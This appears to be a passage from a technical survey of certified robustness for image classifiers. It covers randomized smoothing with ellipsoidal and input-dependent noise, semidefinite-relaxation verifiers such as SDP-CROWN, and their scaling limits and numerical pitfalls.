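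The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and f may still fail on inputs arbitrarily close to the original. It is also statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The method runs f on many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p, so each certificate is false with probability at most α. If α is 0.001, 10,000 certificates may contain about ten false ones. An outsider can check a certificate only by repeating the sampling, because there are no multipliers to verify.

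Sampling also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.9993 for α = 0.001, and the radius is at most 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.8σ. Certifying the ball of radius 2.8 around the earlier box with 10,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.88 per pixel, almost the full range from black to white.

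### Noise in the shape of an ellipsoid

The change of variables works here too. Add the noise Pv, where v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. As a function of u, the classifier f(x + Pu) then receives ordinary noise with σ = 1, so the label stays the same for every change Pu with

‖u‖ < Φ⁻¹(p).

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves this ellipsoidal certificate for any positive definite covariance matrix, so the noise could in principle follow the known covariance of a sensor. In practice it uses a diagonal matrix, as does *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which sets a different noise level for each pixel. A full matrix for an ImageNet input of 150,528 values would have about 23 billion entries.

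Eiras and colleagues choose the ellipsoid's half-widths separately for each input. They maximize its volume while requiring it to contain the largest ball they could certify with equal noise in all directions. The following table gives certified accuracies in percent for classifiers trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. To make the methods comparable, they count only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid.

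| Noise | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level for every input | 71 | 51 | 56 | 41 |
| One level chosen per input | 76 | 62 | 59 | 46 |
| Ellipsoid chosen per input | 85 | 77 | 70 | 62 |

The 1-Lipschitz network LipNeXt reached 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, well below even the first row. However, its guarantee does not involve sampling, and each prediction takes only one run of the network.

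Eiras and colleagues also report large gains in the geometric mean of the half-widths, which measures the ellipsoid's volume. An ellipsoid can have a large mean and still be narrow in some directions. For example, an ellipse with half-widths of 0.1 and 10 has the same geometric mean as the unit disc, but it gives no guarantee against a change of 0.11 in its narrow direction.

### When the noise depends on the input

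The certificate assumes that the smoothed classifier uses the same noise for the original input and the changed one. If a rule sets the noise separately for each input, a small change to the input may also change the noise. Suppose f returns class A for numbers between −1 and 1, and class B otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, class A has a probability of 95% and the certified radius is 0.84. If the rule switches to σ = 5 at x = 0.1, class A's probability falls to 16% and the label becomes B, even though x = 0.1 is well within the certified radius.

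Eiras and colleagues fix this by storing earlier inputs and their certified regions. A new input inside a stored region must get a consistent label, and in their tests the classifier abstains whenever two regions overlap. This makes the guarantee sound, but the answer can depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and the running time grows as more inputs are stored. They recommend the method for offline use.

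Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend the ellipsoidal certificate to other noise distributions and report relative gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii (a rise from 10% to about 28%, for example). In one version of their method, a small network chooses the noise for each input. Their theorem does not cover the prediction procedure for this version. They argue that the method is sound because the noise depends only on the clean input and stays fixed under any change, but the procedure computes the noise from whatever input it receives, and a deployed classifier receives only the changed input. Their other two versions avoid this problem by using either a fixed pattern with less noise at the image's centre or one set of noise levels learned for the whole dataset.

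Wong and Kolter's use of smoothing has a similar gap. They add noise to the latent vector and certify the majority vote over different corruptions of the clean image. In use, the classifier would receive an image that is already corrupted and have to corrupt it again. This would be harmless if two successive corruptions combined into one, as two rotations do, but the generator's training does not enforce that. With the highest noise level they tested, they certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a latent radius of 3.9, the median length for recorded corruptions, and none at 10.2.

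In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) give sound certificates for input-dependent noise without a memory. They prove that the noise level may vary between inputs if it is constant within the certified ball. One smoothed model selects a level from a short list, and smoothing certifies a radius within which the selection cannot change. A second smoothed model then classifies the input using that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii, and their probabilities of a false certificate add up. In the example with classes A and B, the selection changes at x = 0.1, so the certified radius could be at most 0.1.

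Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. On CIFAR-10, the gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On ImageNet, they are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing. It certifies balls, but by the same argument the first model could select from a list of ellipsoids. The guarantee would then hold in the part of the chosen ellipsoid where the selection provably stays the same, so a long ellipsoid would help only if the selection were stable along its length.

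## Making the certificates work on larger networks, 2020–2026

A semidefinite program (SDP) is usually tighter than a linear program (LP) because it contains the products of different activations, but these products also make it need more memory and time. If a network has n inputs and neurons in total, the matrix G of products has about n² entries. Each iteration of an interior-point solver factorizes matrices of this size, which takes about n³ operations. Doubling n therefore multiplies the memory by four and the time per iteration by eight.

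The largest network tested in *SDP-CROWN*, ConvLarge, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. It has 65,546 neurons, counting its 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, and 2.47 million parameters. Its matrix G would have 4.3 billion entries and fill 34 gigabytes. *SDP-CROWN* describes SDP solvers as prohibitively slow above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialized hardware.

Since the ReLU constraints only multiply activations from adjacent layers, one can replace G with a smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers and require the overlapping parts to agree. For 784 inputs and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, this replaces a matrix of 1,685 rows with one of 885 rows and eight of 201, which cuts the n³ computation by a factor of about six. Splitting the matrix helps less when single layers are large. In ConvLarge, the first two hidden layers alone have 40,960 neurons, and splitting only halves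 the computation.

### Stopping early with a valid bound

Dathathri and colleagues (2020) developed a memory-efficient solver for the dual problem, the search for multipliers. It is a *first-order* method, which follows gradients instead of factorizing matrices. The solver can multiply the dual matrix by vectors using the network's own layers, so it doesn't need to store the matrix's n² entries.

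First-order methods approach the optimum slowly, so in practice they stop before reaching it. Any multipliers found by then still give a valid bound after a correction. In DeepSDP, the proof requires a sum of quadratic expressions in the vector (x, z, 1) to be nonpositive everywhere. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the sum's matrix, κ, is still positive. If interval arithmetic shows that the vector's squared length is at most R² for all allowed inputs, then the sum is at most κR² for those inputs. Adding κR² to the claimed bound therefore makes it valid.

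Take the single neuron z = max(0, x) with inputs from −1 to 1. Multipliers of ½ for the input constraint and 1 for the ReLU equation prove that z ≤ 1. If the solver stops at 0.2 and 1 instead, the expression

z − 1 + 0.2(1 − x²) + (zx − z²)

is positive for some x and z, so it no longer proves this bound. But the largest eigenvalue of its matrix is about 0.103, and the squared length 1 + x² + z² is at most 3. The expression is therefore at most 0.31, which proves that z ≤ 1.31.

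The correction needs an upper bound on κ, which power iteration does not give if it stops early.

### Low-rank factorization

Chiu and Zhang (2023) instead wrote G as RRᵀ, where R has only r columns. This product is positive semidefinite for every R, and storing R takes nr numbers instead of n². But the constraints on G become quadratic in R, so the resulting problem is nonconvex and the solver may stop at a local optimum. This is more serious than stopping early in the dual, because the relaxation's global maximum is an upper bound on the damage, but a local maximum can be lower than the true worst case.

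In the problem of splitting three objects into two groups, the rows of R are the three unit vectors that replace the signs. If R has one column, each row is 1 or −1, so a gradual search cannot leave its starting point. If the search starts with all three objects in one group, it returns a score of −3, although a score of 1 is possible.

To restore the guarantee, one computes multipliers from the optimality conditions at the point where the search stopped. With two objects together and the third apart, these are 0, 0 and 1. They would prove a bound of 1, their sum, if the expression

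x₃² + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

were nonnegative for all numbers. It isn't, because its matrix has an eigenvalue of −½. Raising each multiplier by ½ removes the negative eigenvalue and gives a valid bound of 2.5. If R has two columns, the vectors can move to 120 degrees apart, where the optimality conditions give three multipliers of ½. The expression is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which is never negative. This proves the bound of 1.5 and also shows that the search found the relaxation's global optimum.

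*SDP-CROWN* compares its method with a low-rank solver on a small MNIST network with 994 neurons, for input changes within a Euclidean ball of radius 1. The solver certified 53% of 200 images, close to the upper bound of 54% given by attacks, and took about 0.3 hours per image. It was too slow for the other eight networks.

Chiu and colleagues later reused this network with the same radius and settings, and their attacks lowered the limit to 50.5%. Several other verifiers have identical results in the two papers, which suggests that the images were the same too. If so, at most 101 of the 200 images are safe, and at least five of the 106 low-rank certificates were false. An unreported difference between the two tests could also explain the discrepancy.

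### One multiplier for a whole layer

*SDP-CROWN* solves no large SDP at all. It uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive a better formula for bound propagation.

Bound propagation works backwards from the output to find a lower bound on the classification margin. The margin is a linear function c·max(0, z) of the last hidden activations, where z is the input to that layer's ReLUs. Replacing each ReLU with a straight line gives a lower bound g·z + h that is linear in z. Since z is a linear function of the previous layer's activations, repeating this step layer by layer gives a bound that is linear in the network's input. The minimum of that bound over a ball has an exact formula.

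The usual method chooses the lines so that they are valid over a box. This suits a box of input changes, but for a ball it makes the offset h too low. Suppose n neurons receive inputs z from a ball of radius ρ around zero, and the margin is minus the sum of their outputs. In the enclosing box, each zᵢ ranges from −ρ to ρ, and the chord max(0, zᵢ) ≤ ½zᵢ + ½ρ gives

margin ≥ −½(z₁ + … + zₙ) − ½nρ.

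But max(0, zᵢ) equals ½(zᵢ + |zᵢ|), and the sum of the |zᵢ| is at most √n·ρ in the ball. The bound can therefore keep the same slopes and use an offset of −½√n·ρ, which is smaller in magnitude by a factor of √n. For n = 784 and ρ = 1, the lowest value over the ball is −406 for the first bound and −28 for the improved bound, which matches the true worst case.

The theorem that limits the gain in the offset to √n covers a single layer of n ReLUs with a ball centred at zero. (The conclusion of *SDP-CROWN* calls this a one-neuron network, but for one neuron the factor would be 1.)

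Theorem 4.1 gives the offset for any ball, with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For any slopes g and any λ > 0,

c·max(0, z) ≥ g·z − ½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)

holds throughout the ball, where

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

*SDP-CROWN* derives this from the dual of an SDP, but one can also check it directly. In the ball, ½λ(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to c·max(0, z) − g·z can only lower the value. The resulting expression is a constant plus a separate term for each neuron. If zᵢ ≥ 0, that term is

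(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)zᵢ + ½λzᵢ².

If zᵢ = −v is negative, neuron i contributes (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)v + ½λv². For v ≥ 0, av + ½λv² is at least −min(a, 0)²/(2λ), so each neuron contributes at least −φᵢ²/(2λ). Adding these bounds to the constant ½λ(‖ẑ‖² − ρ²) gives the theorem.

The single multiplier λ accounts for the whole ball, whereas a dense SDP has about n² unknowns per layer. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the program can improve λ by gradient steps and stop at any time. For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the exact offset for every choice of slopes.

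A worked example in *SDP-CROWN* uses inputs within distance 1 of (1, 1). The ReLUs in the first layer are always on for these inputs, and the output simplifies to −|x₁ − x₂|. The second layer receives x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Bound propagation allows each of these to range from −2 to 2 and proves that the output is at least −2. The paper's method places the pair in a disc of radius 2 and proves that the output is at least −√2. This is the best possible bound, because the output reaches −√2 when the two input coordinates each move by 1/√2 in opposite directions.

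Away from zero, the formula can be looser than the box method. The earlier neuron with inputs from −1.8 to 0.2 has a largest output of 0.2, but the theorem gives a bound of 0.3125 at best, the same as the basic SDP. An extension adds each neuron's chord with its own multiplier, which lowers the bound to 0.2.

The same extension replaces the ball with an ellipsoid with half-widths dᵢ along the coordinate axes. Without the chords, the offset becomes

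−½(λ(1 − Σ(ẑᵢ/dᵢ)²) + ‖φ‖²/λ),

with

φᵢ = dᵢ·min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ/dᵢ², gᵢ + λẑᵢ/dᵢ², 0).

This follows from Theorem 4.1 by writing zᵢ as dᵢ times a new variable, because multiplying by a positive number before or after a ReLU has the same effect. Rotations do not have this property, so the formula does not cover tilted ellipsoids.

### Results for Euclidean balls

*SDP-CROWN* tested its method on ConvLarge with a ball of radius 8/255, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The network classified 74% of the 200 test images correctly, and attacks showed that certified accuracy could not exceed 72.5%. The new method certified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Three verifiers based on bound propagation, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and BICCOS, certified 2.5%, 5% and 6%. The last two also search over cases and took almost five minutes per image. Multiplying the layer norms certified 47.5% with a single calculation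 that took 1.2 seconds.

A change of length 8/255 can alter one colour value by eight of the 256 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a level each.

The method also benefited from the choice of test networks. It needs a ball containing each layer's possible inputs, and calculates the radius by multiplying the input radius by the norms of the layers in between. All the test networks had been trained in a way that kept these norms small. Even so, a search over cases certified more on the small MNIST network, up to 41% compared with the method's 32.5%, though it took 173 seconds per image instead of 2.5.

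Chiu and colleagues extended the method in 2026 to networks trained without this restriction. As described earlier, their method keeps the tilted ellipsoid that results from multiplying by a weight matrix. Its proof resembles the one above, but each neuron gets its own multiplier λⱼ. Let the previous layer's activations be x̂ + Du, where D is a diagonal matrix of half-widths and ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The proof then needs a number σ that satisfies

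λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + λₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)² ≤ σ

for every allowed u. The left-hand side equals u·Mu, where M = DWᵀΛWD and Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, so σ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of M.

The original method uses ‖WD‖² times the largest λⱼ. The new one chooses positive scaling factors lᵢ and takes the largest value, over all rows i, of

Mᵢᵢ + the sum over j ≠ i of (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|.

This is at least the largest eigenvalue, so any scaling factors give a valid bound. Suppose the layer takes inputs (x₁, x₂) from the unit disc and computes x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₁ − 0.1x₂, and the multipliers are 1 and 0. The largest eigenvalue of M is 1.01. The original formula gives 2, the row sums without scaling give 1.1, and the row sums with scaling l = (1, 0.1) give 1.01, which equals the largest eigenvalue.

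In a convolutional layer, most entries of M are zero because two inputs interact only if some neuron receives both. The program therefore does not need to store the full matrix.

Chiu and colleagues report these certified accuracies, in percent, for Euclidean balls. The last two networks were trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants. The new method used tilted ellipsoids only in the first layer of these two networks. On the first two networks, it used the same balls as *SDP-CROWN* but also optimized the slopes g, which *SDP-CROWN* takes from α-CROWN.

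| Network and radius | Attack limit | Layer norms | α-CROWN | *SDP-CROWN* | New method | New method with search over cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network, 1.0 | 50.5 | 29 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Convolutional MNIST network, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10 network, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |

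On ConvLarge, the new method took 7.7 seconds per image, or 14.3 with the search. At most 2% of the images remain undecided, meaning they are neither certified nor successfully attacked. On the last network, the share is 14.5%.

### Cascades and many classes for boxes

Boxes, where each pixel has its own limit, avoid the enclosing-box problem, and ordinary bound propagation is a much stronger competitor there. In their main experiments, Maleki and colleagues use sparse second-order cone programs (SOCPs) that add at most 32 selected products per hidden layer to the LP. The selection favours neurons that can switch on or off, have a wide range of inputs and strongly affect the margin.

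They tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. The LP certified 12.3% of the images, the SOCP 52.3%, and the full SDP 86.2%. The SOCP took 0.31 minutes per image, and the full SDP took 329 minutes.

The cascade mentioned earlier tries the LP, the SOCP and the SDP in turn on each wrong class, and stops processing an image if the SDP fails for any class. It certified the same 86.2% in 71 minutes per image, or 45 minutes with a faster version of the SDP stage. The reported time saving of 86.3% is based on the 45-minute figure. An earlier cascade, which passes whole images from one method to the next, took 168 minutes when it began with the LP and 92 when it began with the SOCP.

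The saving is relative to a slow baseline. Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2018 that their SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a network of the same size, though with different hardware and software. The cascade still depends on the SDP for the hardest classes, so it does not remove the n³ scaling.

On convolutional networks with up to about 417,000 parameters, the SOCP certified about as many images as α,β-CROWN, usually within two percentage points. It was slower on CIFAR-10, taking about 305 seconds per image compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. In two tests with larger boxes on MNIST, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory because its search stored too many cases. The SOCP finished both tests but certified only about 8% and 7% of the images.

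The number of classes is another source of cost, since an SDP verifier normally solves one problem per wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine these problems into one. They introduce a variable βⱼ for each wrong class, which is 1 for the most dangerous class and 0 for the others, and minimize

y_correct − (β₁y₁ + … + βₖyₖ),

where the yⱼ are the class scores. The minimum is the smallest margin over all wrong classes, so a nonnegative lower bound certifies the image against all of them at once. The products of βⱼ with the scores are quadratic, which an SDP can relax in the usual way.

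Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that stay on for every allowed input, substituting the linear expression each one computes. This can create products between activations in non-adjacent layers, which the smaller matrices do not contain. They replace those products with linear bounds, so the program gets faster but looser.

The outcome depends on the network:

| Network and change per input value | One SDP for all classes | One SDP per class |
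|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100, 0.026 | 25 of 96 certified, 5,896 seconds | 41 of 96 certified, 559 seconds |
| MNIST, 9×200, 0.015 | 71 of 100 certified, 5,054 seconds | 56 of 100 certified, 906 seconds |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139 certified, 2,091 seconds | 72,136 seconds for one image |

With ten classes, the combined problem was slower and did not always certify more images. With 100 classes, it cut the time from about 20 hours to 35 minutes. But the last row covers only the 139 of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, and the allowed change is about a quarter of a brightness level per colour value.

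### When the solver fails

Deep networks pose another obstacle besides the amount of computation. Interior-point solvers work best when the SDP is *strictly feasible*, which means some matrix satisfies all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Without such a matrix, the bound from the best multipliers may not equal the relaxation's optimum, and the solver may lack a reliable test for when to stop.

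Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how close the constraints come to excluding every positive definite matrix. They used box uncertainty, images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels and networks with 20 neurons per layer. For each network, they solved another SDP to find how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. On MNIST, this value averaged 2×10⁻⁵ with two layers, 2×10⁻⁶ with four and 4×10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems and returned values that were zero up to numerical error. With 16 layers, it finished none, even though it used 512-bit arithmetic, eight times the usual precision.

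The limits on each neuron can cause this. If an activation lies between l and u, the relaxation's constraint (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0 forces the smallest eigenvalue of G to be at most (u − l)²/4. A single neuron with u − l = 0.0001 therefore limits this eigenvalue to at most 2.5×10⁻⁹. A neuron that is always off forces it to zero, unless bound propagation detects this and the program removes the neuron first.

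Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies and solved 88% of the problems on which existing methods had failed. They conclude that the limits on hidden activations bring no benefit and harm feasibility. But in 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues had found the limits helpful, since their relaxation certified fewer than 10% of images without them. Removing the limits may thus make the solver more stable but loosen the bound.

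When the SDP is no longer strictly feasible, the relaxation remains sound because its true optimum still bounds the damage. But the number the solver returns may be wrong, so the multipliers need a separate check, as they do when the solver stops early.

Even when a solver succeeds, rounding can leave it with multipliers for which the dual matrix has an eigenvalue on the wrong side of zero by, say, 10⁻⁸. The proof then fails without the correction κR². For a network the size of ConvLarge, with activations of up to 10, R² can reach 6.6 million, which makes the correction 0.066. That is more than the margin of 0.044 that would certify a radius of 8/255 for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Tighter limits on the activations reduce the correction.

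The formula in *SDP-CROWN* avoids part of this problem, because rounding λ only changes which valid bound it gives. The program must still round safely when it calculates the offset, and it must use true upper bounds on the layer norms. Chiu and colleagues use row sums to bound an eigenvalue from above without iteration, but rounding affects these sums too.

A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can also be false for the program that runs the network. In standard single precision, adding 100 million to a number between 0 and 4 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. If a network does this to its input in two successive layers, its output in exact arithmetic equals its input. A proof that the output is at least 0.5 for inputs from 0.5 to 1 is therefore mathematically correct, but the program returns 0 for all of those inputs.

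### The largest certified networks and those in use

Some certificates cover networks larger than ConvLarge. Chiu and colleagues note that bound propagation scales to millions of neurons, though its bounds are generally looser than those of SDPs. The LipNeXt networks, whose layers satisfy a Lipschitz bound by construction, have up to two billion parameters, about 800 times as many as ConvLarge. Randomized smoothing can certify large ImageNet classifiers, though its guarantees are only statistical.

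Methods based on semidefinite relaxations work on networks that others have already trained, but the largest network in these experiments, ConvLarge, is small by current standards. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 70,000 times as many. ConvLarge also misclassifies about a quarter of unmodified test images. At 7.7 seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 21 hours.

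All the networks in these experiments are fully connected or convolutional and use ReLUs. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with comparable certified radii. Quadratic constraints can describe the products of activations in an attention layer exactly, but the softmax needs a further relaxation, and the number of products grows quickly with the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a single attention head computes up to a million scores. With a million rows, one per score, the matrix in a dense SDP would have a trillion entries.
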